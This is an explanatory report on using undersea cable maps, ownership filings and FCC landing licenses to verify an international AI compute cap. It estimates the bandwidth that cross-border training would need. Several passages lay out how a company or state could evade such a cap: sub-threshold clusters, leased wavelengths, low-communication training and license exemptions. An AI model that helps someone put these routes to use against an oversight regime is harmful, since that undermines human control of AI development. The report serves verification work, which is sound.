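# Submarine Cable Registries and Landing Licenses as Evidence of Cross-Border AI Training Links

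## How undersea cables work and why a verifier would care about them

Undersea cables are bundles of glass fiber on the seabed that carry almost all data moving between continents. Telephone companies jointly built most of the older ones, but in the last decade the largest cloud and internet companies have become leading builders and buyers. Governments license the points where cables come ashore, regulators collect filings on who owns them, and several publishers map them. These records are unusually open for critical infrastructure, and they may help verify compliance with an international limit on artificial intelligence, though they were not created for that purpose.

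Such a limit would probably include a compute cap, meaning an agreed limit on the AI computing power that one site, company or country may hold or use for training. A company could evade a cap on each site or country by pooling, which means training a single model at two or more sites in different countries while keeping each site under the limit. Pooling across a sea generally needs a cable. The verifier, the body or state that checks whether parties keep to an agreement, would have to determine whether a company or state can join computing sites across a border in this way, and whether any public record would show it.

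### From one site to the other

Suppose a data center in South Carolina sends data to one in northern Spain. The data travels as light through land fiber, which runs to the coast in ducts beside roads, railways or power lines. It then reaches a landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore and joins land networks. Submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) turns the data into light that can travel the length of the undersea fiber, and matching equipment in Spain turns the light back into data. On newer cables, the owner often places the SLTE in a data center some way inland, and the landing station does little more than supply power. The landing station a verifier sees on a map may therefore not be where the traffic starts or ends.

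The cable is about as thick as a garden hose in deep water and thicker near land, where steel armor protects it from anchors and fishing gear. Light fades as it travels through glass, so every 60 to 100 km the cable passes through a repeater, a sealed housing with amplifiers that strengthen the light. Equipment at the landing stations powers the repeaters by sending a direct current of about one ampere, at 10,000 volts or more, through a copper conductor in the cable. This supply has to serve every amplifier on the route, which limits how many fibers a long cable can hold. Cables up to about 300 km long can work without repeaters and may hold dozens of fiber pairs, sometimes about a hundred. Some long cables also fork on the seabed at a branching unit, so that one system serves several countries. At the far end, the signal passes through the same parts in reverse order, from the landing station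 and SLTE to the land fiber and the data center.

Engineers and owners count capacity in fiber pairs, each made of two glass fibers, one for each direction. Many older ocean cables have four to eight pairs, and new ones often have 16 to 24. Each pair carries many wavelengths, or colors of light, and each wavelength is a separate data channel that typically carries hundreds of gigabits per second. Fifty wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second make 20 terabits per second, roughly what one pair on a new Atlantic cable can carry each way. Anjana, which Meta built between South Carolina and northern Spain, has 24 pairs and a design capacity of about 480 terabits per second, or 20 per pair.

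A cable's design capacity can differ from what it can carry today, which depends on the equipment at its ends. Lit capacity has that equipment installed and working, and unlit capacity is what the owners could add by installing more. If the owners of a 24-pair cable have fully equipped six pairs, the cable has 120 terabits per second lit and 360 unlit. On the large ocean routes, the lit share has usually been well under half. Lighting more takes new hardware at the two ends but no ship, so monitoring ships would not reveal the upgrade. Newer terminal equipment has also often raised the capacity of old cables above the design figure.

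Delay is simpler because equipment upgrades can't eliminate it. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometer of fiber adds about 5 microseconds.

| Length of fiber | Example | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | A narrow strait | 0.25 milliseconds |
| 6,000 km | An Atlantic crossing | 30 milliseconds |
| 10,000 km | A Pacific crossing | 50 milliseconds |

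A round trip takes twice as long as each one-way figure. Delay depends on the length of the fiber, which bends around hazards and runs inland at both ends, so real delays are somewhat longer than the straight-line distance on a map would suggest.

### Why training needs a link at all

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training starts with useless values and corrects them in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions of what comes next with the real text, and calculate how far and in which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. This list of corrections is called the gradient. The chips apply it and move on to the next batch. Llama's training run used about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of about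 16 million, so it took roughly a million steps.

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through the Llama case with groups of 128 chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, which takes about six seconds. Each group's gradient reflects only that share, so the groups must average their gradients before any of them takes the next step, or their copies of the model will drift apart. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so every group sends and receives some 810 gigabytes at each step. Training is synchronous when all sites exchange updates at every step. Low-communication methods, such as the DiLoCo family, let sites work alone for many steps between exchanges, so they send far less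 data.

Inside a group, the chips usually split the model itself and pass partial results back and forth many times within one training step, which a long cable would slow badly. Between groups, an Atlantic round trip of 60 milliseconds is about one percent of a six-second step, so distance alone does not rule out pooling chips across the ocean. The harder question is how much data the link can carry. Scher and Thiergart note that for its early Gemini models, Google kept the divided model inside each large block of chips and averaged gradients over the longer links between blocks in several data centers.

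### What the proposals say about links between sites

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the strictest detailed proposal for a compute cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, and Aaron Scher is an author of both papers. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models that already exist.

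The draft also covers small groups of chips. States would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and list it in a register updated at least every 90 days. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit is 16 because that many chips need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cheater with one unregistered cluster would wait a long time. But a hundred clusters of 16 chips, each just small enough to stay off the register, would reach 10^24 in about a week if they could be pooled without losing efficiency.

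Scher and colleagues include network links in their definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to run workloads together. The 25-gigabit threshold is low for an undersea cable, only a sixteenth of the capacity of a single 400-gigabit wavelength. Two halves of a cluster on opposite sides of an ocean would therefore legally be one cluster, and the register would have to list the interconnects. Article V makes each state responsible for clusters within its own jurisdiction, but it does not settle who registers a cluster split between two countries. If the link is slower than 25 gigabits, only the clause on shared workloads applies, and to use it a verifier needs to know what the chips are doing as well as how they are connected.

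In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across distant data centers will work with minimal loss of efficiency, and conclude that any rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. The efficiency assumption is deliberately pessimistic, made for planning and not measured. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. A state that wanted 100,000 chips could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing only about 6 megawatts, which they think a state could hide. They also think a government set on cheating would pay for the split even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, because searching for suspicious buildings would miss too much.

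Neither argument requires the sites to be in different countries, but a per-country cap gives a reason to spread them across borders. A state at its limit gains nothing by opening another site at home, but it could gain from a partner abroad that is still under its cap.

The proposals for finding or blocking the links mostly rely on measures inside the data center. Scher and Thiergart favor physically limiting the connections of each group of chips. In their worked example, 128 chips could communicate freely with each other but exchange only about one megabit per second with the outside, which is enough to answer users in text but far too little to share gradients. Inspectors and cameras would check the network equipment. This looks reliable for chips that a state has declared and opened to inspection, but it does nothing about undeclared chips, which are the ones a cheater would pool.

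Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cover a wider range of methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Their ten methods include satellite images, whistleblowers and chips that report their own misuse. The violations they want to detect include a data center exceeding an agreed networking limit, though they suggest no figure for the limit. They acknowledge that methods requiring no access to the suspected country can fail when someone spreads computing over several smaller sites. They do not mention cable records. Scher and colleagues also leave cable records out of their eleven tools for locating chips, which include sales records, power monitoring and interviews with technicians. Scher and Thiergart's two approaches to locating chips, physical inspection and chips that report their own position, do not use cable records either.

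The omission is understandable, because these tools all exist to find chips and a cable license will never show where a chip is. Once a verifier has identified or suspects two sites, cable records might help with the narrower question of whether those sites could work together, and over whose fiber. A state could also use public cable records without the other side's consent, so they would belong in the same group of methods where Wasil and colleagues put customs data and financial intelligence.

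In the talk *Escaping the Matrix*, however, Mauldin (2024), a research director at the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, found no definite answer to how AI would affect demand for undersea capacity. Much depends on whether a developer trains and runs a model within one city or spreads it over data centers around the world. Mauldin also described investment in new cables as modest compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips, data centers and power. A company that wanted to pool two sites might not need a new cable. It could light or lease capacity on an existing one, and a verifier watching cable maps for new entries would then miss the link.

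Four kinds of public record can provide evidence of cross-border AI training links. A landing license is a government's permission to bring an undersea cable ashore and operate it, and the application often names the owners and landing points. Maps and lists from commercial publishers and volunteers give routes, dates and sometimes the number of fiber pairs. Ownership and capacity filings can show which companies hold a share of a cable and, in some countries, how much of it they have activated. Border permits are relevant when sites can be linked over land, where the link may be a few kilometers of fiber over a bridge or beside a railway.

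## How much data training across borders must move

The bandwidth two sites need to train one model together depends on how many parameters they exchange, how many bits they use for each one, how many training steps they take between exchanges, and how long each step lasts.

*bandwidth = (parameters exchanged × bits per parameter) ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)*

Each site must send data at the resulting rate and receive it at the same rate, so the result can be compared directly with a fiber pair's capacity in each direction. The formula assumes that the chips keep computing while the data crosses, so the transfer can take as long as the computing does. If the chips must wait for the data, it has to cross in a fraction of that time, which requires a much larger link.

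The formula does not include the number of chips because the chips at each site first average their gradients over fast local connections and send out only one averaged gradient. A site with 100,000 chips sends no more per step than a site with 1,000. Adding sites does raise the traffic, but if the sites pass gradients around a ring, each link carries at most twice the two-site figure, however many sites join.

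### A model with a trillion parameters

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters, use 16 bits for each number they exchange, and take ten seconds per step. If they exchange gradients at every step, each site sends 16 terabits every ten seconds, or 1.6 terabits per second. Exchanging every 24 steps brings the average down to about 67 gigabits per second, and also rounding each number to 4 bits brings it down further, to about 17.

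| Exchange | Bandwidth each way | Share of a fiber pair (20 terabits per second) | Wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 1.6 terabits per second | 8% | 4 |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits | 67 gigabits per second | 0.3% | One-sixth of one |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 17 gigabits per second | 0.1% | One twenty-fourth of one |

Ten seconds is a mid-range step time for large runs. Scher and Thiergart's Llama example had steps of about six seconds, while Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report about 20 seconds for Meta's training on nearly 100,000 chips. Shorter steps need proportionally more bandwidth. Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, assume an exchange every second and so arrive at links of around ten terabits per second for a trillion-parameter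 model.

Even the rate for synchronizing at every training step would use less than a tenth of one fiber pair on a new Atlantic cable. The lowest rate in the table would fit on a link slower than 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty automatically counts connected chips as one cluster.

The formula covers data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model. Two sites can also split the model between layers, with one running the early layers and the other the late ones. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, compared the ways of dividing a model and concluded that only these two methods suit long links, because the others need heavy traffic inside every layer. They generally prefer the split between layers. The link then carries intermediate results for every token in the batch. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 4.2 terabits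 each way per step, compared with 6.5 for the gradient, so the saving is modest. The batch also crosses in many small pieces that depend on one another, so delays add up. The sites can't skip exchanges, because neither can finish a step alone.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in 2025 by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public design for a very large training run over long links. Few places in the United States could supply a 10-gigawatt data center, so Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The design puts a data center beside each plant and joins the sites with 4,800 km of fiber. Together they would hold about 3.7 million chips, enough for a run about 100 times larger than the one behind Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

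The capacity of the links follows from a chain of assumptions:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. Batches above about 1.1 billion tokens bring little further benefit, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps.
3. To finish in 100 days, each step can last about 4.8 seconds, which Epoch AI rounds to five.
4. The exchange may lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, so it has to finish within 250 milliseconds.
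5. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 km. The gradient, 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). At 6 petabits per second it crosses in about 190 milliseconds, which just fits the budget.

The 6-petabit figure therefore depends on the 250-millisecond limit. If the transfer could take the full five seconds, it would need about 230 terabits per second, a twenty-sixth as much. That is close to the 200-terabit capacity of MAREA, an Atlantic cable that Epoch AI mentions for scale.

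Real training would fall between the two figures. Epoch AI calls its assumption pessimistic because the chips can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while they are still working on the earlier ones. But the gradient is complete only when the chips have worked back through the whole batch. To use all five seconds, they would have to start the next step before the previous step's corrections arrived, and apply those corrections late.

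The trillion-parameter example needs far less even under the strict rule. Five percent of a ten-second step is half a second, and an Atlantic round trip uses 60 milliseconds of it. Moving 16 terabits in the remaining 440 milliseconds takes about 36 terabits per second, or two fiber pairs.

Epoch AI estimates that the network it describes would cost about $410 million, roughly $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is about 0.2% of the combined cost of the buildings (about $90 billion) and server racks (about $150 billion).

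That price applies only on land. Digging costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while the glass for 120 fiber pairs adds only about $6,700, so extra capacity is cheap once the trench is open. On the seabed, the power supply limits how many pairs a long cable can hold. Each pair also carries less, roughly 20 terabits per second on a new Atlantic cable compared with the 51 or so that Epoch AI assumes on land. Sending six petabits per second across the Atlantic would therefore take about 300 pairs, or a dozen cables the size of Anjana.

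Meta plans a cable between the United States and France that would be the first to carry a petabit per second across an ocean, according to DCD's *Meta plans Petal, the first transoceanic subsea cable at petabit capacity*, and six of those would be enough. Ocean cables cost a few hundred million dollars each, so a dozen Anjanas would cost several billion. That is perhaps ten times the price of the land network, but only about 2 percent of the cost of the buildings and racks. Time would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, since it would take years to get the permits, factory slots and ship time for a dozen new cables on one route. If the sites can spread the transfer over the whole step, they need only about 12 fiber pairs, or half of one Anjana.

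### Exchanging less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, the best known low-communication method, in 2023. A round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for *H* steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training algorithm, the inner optimizer.
2. Each site subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, or outer gradient, sums up everything the site learned in the round.
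3. The sites exchange these differences and average them. With *M* sites, the average is Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum of (starting parameters − site *m*'s current parameters).
4. Every site applies Δ to the starting copy with a second algorithm, the outer optimizer, which also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. The result is the starting copy for the next round.

Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. But the whole model still crosses the link in one burst at the end of each round, so peak traffic does not fall. A site must either rent a link large enough for the burst or leave its chips idle during the transfer.

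Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, removes the burst by dividing the model into fragments and sending each one at a different point in the round while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments and rounds of 24 steps, one fragment leaves at every step. In the trillion-parameter example, each fragment has about 42 billion parameters, and sending one every ten seconds takes the same 67 gigabits per second as before, but as a steady stream.

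The sites still have to wait for one another, though, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, removes that dependence too. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and reports its progress after every step to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported (one, in most of the experiments), then allows a short grace period for others to catch up. It collects the fragment from the learners that are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. Then it applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions. If a learner drops out, the others continue without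 it.

The paper simulates how much bandwidth a model with 5 billion parameters needs, for two or eight data centers and for steps of one or five seconds. It measures utilization, the share of time the chips spend computing rather than waiting for data. The table gives the gigabits per second needed for 90 percent utilization, with the figure for 99 percent in parentheses.

| Data centers and step length | Exchange at every step | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
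|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centers, 1 second | 104 (195) | 1.7 (2.2) | 0.43 (0.53) |
| 2 centers, 5 seconds | 21 (49) | 0.34 (0.43) | 0.08 (0.11) |
| 8 centers, 1 second | 183 (391) | 3.0 (3.8) | 0.75 (0.94) |
| 8 centers, 5 seconds | 37 (49) | 0.59 (0.75) | 0.15 (0.19) |

For two centers and one-second steps, the simple formula gives 80 gigabits per second if the centers exchange data at every step and 3.3 if they do so every 24 steps. Both are within a factor of two of the simulated figures at 90 percent, which is close enough to judge whether a cable has sufficient capacity.

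Douillard and colleagues tested whether reducing traffic makes the model worse by training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, both with ordinary training and with eight decoupled learners. Ordinary training averaged 70.1 on the text tests and 58.7 on the image tests, and the decoupled learners averaged 69.8 and 58.8. In a smaller model, compressing the exchanged numbers to 4 bits raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. So 4 bits looks like the lowest usable precision with simple rounding.

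Two other results from the paper matter for partners in different countries, who may not own the same chips or have them free at the same hours. In one experiment, learners ran on two generations of Google's chips, which left the slowest 18 percent behind the fastest, and a further 10 percent variation in speed was added on purpose. The model was about as good as one trained with every learner waiting for the slowest. In another experiment, extra learners joined for parts of the run, imitating computing capacity that is free only at night. Adding up to 12 learners to a base of four cut training time by 38 percent, with the same total computation and about the same quality.

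To test Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances, Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as with the same eight learners in a single data center. Ordinary training, which synchronizes at every step, was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same links. They call this last comparison somewhat contrived because they reserved no extra bandwidth, whereas a serious project would. The Decoupled DiLoCo result is more reliable, though the model was about a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter example. They also report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models and token budgets grow.

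### What developers have trained over long links

Exchanging gradients at every step also works over long distances when the link is good. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 of its GPUs, first with all of them in Chicago and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, although a round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice what light would need in a straight fiber. The actual route was therefore probably much longer than the map distance. The software sent the gradient in small pieces and overlapped the long-distance traffic with work the chips were doing locally. NVIDIA sells both the chips and the software, and it did not give the capacity of the link. By the formula, ten-second steps would require about 540 gigabits per second, less than the capacity of two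 wavelengths.

The runs that have crossed oceans used ordinary internet connections and much smaller models. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, across three continents. It used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and 8 bits per number. Epoch AI reports that the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data, so exchanges took up about 16 percent of the time. Sending 80 gigabits in 7 minutes takes about 190 megabits per second, which a good office connection can supply. Epoch AI also found the finished model about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of computing.

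Covenant-72B, a 2026 run with 72 billion parameters, was about seven times larger. Anyone with enough hardware could join or leave during training. The participants used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with heavy compression. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, gives scores on four standard tests. The 72B model beat INTELLECT-1 on all four, by 61.1 to 32.7 on the one with the widest gap. *Covenant-72B* (2026), the report on the finished run, calls the model broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. One of those models is Meta's LLaMA-2 from 2023, so the standard is not recent.

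By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 72B run took about 4 × 10^23 operations and INTELLECT-1 about 6 × 10^22. Both are above the 10^22 threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval, but below the 10^24 threshold for its ban.

The loss in model quality varies a lot with the setup. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained with DiLoCo across three supercomputers of different types. Communication added only 6 percent to the running time when the sites synchronized every 1,000 steps. But after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training at one site. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which going from one DiLoCo site to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Google DeepMind's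 April 2026 results show almost no penalty at eight sites, so a factor of 1.5 probably overstates the loss for two or three well-run sites.

All of these runs are far smaller than frontier runs. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. Decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold, so at that pace they would be the same size in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this growth would last long enough, because volunteers and small firms would struggle to gather the chips, and it expected that bandwidth would not be the limit. A company or state that wants to evade a cap already has the chips, and it can lease wavelengths, whereas volunteers rely on home connections that upload about 60 megabits per second.

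Frontier developers spread training across buildings and sites. Google did so with its early Gemini models, and OpenAI has said it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Meta's cluster of about 100,000 chips spans several neighboring buildings, and Salpekar and colleagues describe how Meta keeps each copy of the model within a single building. The newest examples are larger but not more spread out. Meta trained its Muse models on Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale cluster described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026).

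No developer has publicly reported training a frontier model across a national border. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers seldom say where they train. But they have had little reason to do it, since the United States has enough land and power for frontier training runs, even if finding both in one place is hard.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The bandwidth figures so far concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use much of their computing for work that needs less data exchange, such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, and chips in different places can generate them independently.

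Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect training run in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used about four times as much computing as the ones that did the learning. In this style of training, the generating machines can use an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, so they can keep working while a new version is being sent.

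The learning site in such a run sends out new parameters, and the generating sites send back text, which takes far less bandwidth. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter every ten minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second. A remote site that writes a million tokens per second, at four bytes per token, sends back only about 32 megabits per second. Both figures are rough, but they show that a project could keep four-fifths of its chips abroad on a connection far too small for training that synchronizes sites at every step.

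Generating synthetic data requires moving even less data. A site abroad can use a finished model to write training text, which has to cross the border only once. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in nine hours. The text also fits on a few hard drives, so such a project doesn't need a cable at all. Whether it counts as pooling depends on how an agreement defines training, but a definition limited to pre-training would leave out a growing share of the work. Epoch AI expected much of the computing in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and it used pure pre-training as a worst case for the network.

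### A strait, the Atlantic and the Pacific

A strait 50 km wide would barely limit training between sites on either side. The delay is negligible, and a cable that short can have a hundred fiber pairs, which could carry about 2 petabits per second.

A commercial equivalent already exists on land. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber sells a service that joins two data centers 83 km apart into a single cluster. The link uses 12 strands (six pairs) of unlit fiber. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement from WEKA, which supplies the storage, gives a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds. That capacity could carry an exchange at every training step for a model of 85 trillion parameters, assuming 16 bits per parameter and ten-second steps.

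Two sites on either side of a strait still cannot split individual layers between them, but this matters little because Meta already avoids doing so between buildings on the same campus. A strait cable may break more often than one in the deep ocean because anchors and fishing gear do most of their damage in shallow water, but it is comparatively easy to repair and there may be a second cable nearby.

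Crossing the Atlantic adds too little delay to matter. A round trip takes about three times as long as the one in NVIDIA's test, which reduced speed by less than 4 percent. Bandwidth becomes a limit only for the largest models. With ten-second steps and 16 bits per number, one fiber pair can carry an exchange at every step for a model of up to 12.5 trillion parameters. A single 400-gigabit wavelength can do the same for 250 billion parameters, or for 6 trillion if the sites exchange every 24 steps. Ordinary cloud connections are much slower. Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5.0 gigabits per second between rented machines in distant cloud regions. At 5 gigabits per second, two sites training a trillion-parameter model could exchange only about every 80 steps, even at 4 bits per number.

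Cable faults matter more than delay on Atlantic routes. A repair in deep water can take weeks, because a ship has to load spare cable, sail to the break, lift both ends and splice them. Sites that exchange data at every training step stop at once when their cable breaks, unless they have arranged capacity on another route. The Atlantic has many cables, so a careful operator could arrange a backup in advance.

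With Decoupled DiLoCo, both sites can keep training during an outage, but a site that has been cut off for long must discard its own version and fetch a fresh copy of the model from a healthy partner. That copy includes the inner optimizer's state, which makes it three times the size of the model. Douillard and colleagues require it to arrive within one round. For the trillion-parameter example, that means moving 48 terabits in 240 seconds, or 200 gigabits per second. A pool that normally needs only 67 gigabits per second would therefore need an additional 200 for a few minutes after every long outage, and the total is still less than one wavelength. The isolated site also loses the work it did during the outage, which matters more than the extra bandwidth.

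A Pacific round trip of 100 milliseconds is only 1 percent of a ten-second step. Each fiber pair carries somewhat less over the longer distance, and there are fewer cables, but the trillion-parameter example would fit comfortably on any recent one. The main worry is cable faults. Many of the routes into East Asia pass through a few narrow areas prone to earthquakes, so a single earthquake can break several cables at once. One off southern Taiwan in 2006 broke nine, and the repairs took about seven weeks. Leasing a second route would not have helped much if it ran through the same waters. Every-step training between California and Taiwan or Hong Kong would be exposed to that risk, while a low-communication run would lose some weeks of one partner's work and then recover.

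### Why companies still prefer one site or one region

If the cables are good enough, the preference for a single site must have other causes, and much of it comes from reliability. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips suffers a failure every 18 minutes. When every failure stops the whole run for ten minutes, only 44 percent of the time goes to useful training. After a good deal of engineering, letting the rest of the cluster continue while one part recovers raised that to 80 percent. Long-distance links add more parts that can fail, and technicians can't quickly reach a fault on the other side of an ocean.

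*Agora* (2026) lists three conditions that large-scale training normally relies on: fast links in a fixed and known layout, chips of one type, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Any of these may be missing in a cross-border pool, and the methods that work without them are new. Epoch AI adds that a single campus is the safer choice if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a new method that needs heavy communication might work only on the campus. Using many sites also means dealing with many sets of permits and local rules, and crossing a national border adds customs, export controls on chips and a second government.

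The main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid in the United States take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Using several medium-sized sites avoids part of that problem, but they can all be in the same country, as the 23 in Epoch AI's design are. Microsoft has described a similar plan, to connect large data centers in different regions for shared training runs.

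Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link several sites when they want more than 10 gigawatts. That forecast is based on power being the scarce resource, so it might not hold for a company that had reached a national compute cap.

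## Landing licenses in the United States

If one of two pooled sites is in the United States and the other is across a sea, the traffic between them will usually come ashore on a cable licensed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026), by a member of the FCC, puts the number of cable systems connecting the country to the world at more than 90, which is few enough for one analyst to read every license file.

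The license requirement dates from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which Congress passed after the Navy had stopped Western Union from landing an unauthorized cable at Miami. The act requires a license to land or operate a submarine cable between the United States and a foreign country, or between two parts of the United States. The government may refuse or revoke a license to win foreign landing rights for American companies, protect American interests abroad, or promote national security. The act gave the decision to the president, and Executive Order 10530 of 1954 delegated it to the FCC. The secretary of state must still approve every grant and revocation, but the FCC can deny an application alone.

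Cables from the mainland to Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories also need a license. A cable between two points on the same coast needs one only if it leaves territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles offshore.

### From application to grant

In early July 2026 the FCC accepted for filing an application from Caribbean Crossings to renew the license for BICS, a cable between Florida and the Bahamas, according to SubTel Forum's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). A license runs for 25 years from the day the cable enters service, so the renewal suggests that BICS entered service around 2001. Renewals go through much the same steps as new licenses.

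Applicants file through the International Communications Filing System (ICFS), an online database that stores each cable's application and later filings under one file number. FCC staff check that the application is complete and then issue a public notice (DA 26-661 for BICS). For a new cable, this notice is often the first dated official sign that the project exists. Outsiders can then comment on the application or ask the FCC to deny it. The FCC put the BICS application on its "non-streamlined" track, so it does not get the faster handling available to simpler cases.

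The application then goes to the State Department and to the national-security agencies known as Team Telecom, formally the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States Telecommunications Services Sector. Until the FCC adopted its newest rules, all cable applications went to Team Telecom (FCC, 2026). The attorney general chairs the committee, the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other members, and the State and Commerce departments advise. A 2020 executive order gives the committee 120 days for a first review and another 90 if the risks need a closer look.

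Team Telecom looks at who owns the applicant, who can access the equipment and from where, and whether a foreign government could use the cable to spy on traffic or interrupt it. It can recommend that the FCC grant the license, refuse it, or grant it on condition that the owners sign a mitigation agreement, a set of security promises that the committee monitors. In 2020 it recommended refusing the Hong Kong leg of the Pacific Light Cable Network, which Google and Meta backed. The two companies reapplied for a license covering only the legs to Taiwan and the Philippines. The committee reviews cables for risks to security and law enforcement, such as espionage and sabotage, so a company could pass its review with a cable meant for pooling.

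The FCC attaches standard conditions to the licenses it grants, and their official text is in its *Second Erratum* (2025). In US waters, the owners must lay the cable along a route approved by the secretary of the Army and move it at their own expense if the Army asks. They must also obey government instructions on the "location and concealment" of the cable and its buildings, which exist to protect them from attack, so the licensing system was never meant to make every detail public.

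Later events add documents to the file. The owners need the FCC's permission to add a landing point in the United States or to sell the license. If they want to join two licensed cables, they must notify the FCC 90 days before building the connection, and the FCC has 60 days to object. The same notice rule applies when someone attaches a new branch to a US-licensed cable to connect two foreign countries. Such a branch needs no US license if it cannot reach the United States directly, but the notice must name the foreign points and explain the relationship between the branch's owner and the licensees. FCC filings can therefore document a link between two countries outside the United States.

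### What an application discloses

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicant/licensee requirements* (2025) requires a company to apply for a landing license if it controls a landing station in the United States, or if it owns or controls at least 5 percent of the cable and uses its US landing points. Applicants must also name anyone who holds at least 10 percent of their shares or votes, which lets a reader trace a little-known subsidiary to its parent.

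Companies that only hold capacity on a cable do not have to apply for a landing license. The FCC decided against including them, partly because they would have greatly increased the number of licensees and partly because it thought that capacity alone, without ownership or equipment, had a negligible effect on national security. That may be right about espionage, but the exemption also covers a company that leases a few wavelengths between two data centers, which is an obvious candidate for violating a compute cap.

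The Code of Federal Regulations' *Initial application for a cable landing license* specifies what an application must contain. The table leaves out routine items such as contact details.

| Item | Open to the public by default |
|---|---|
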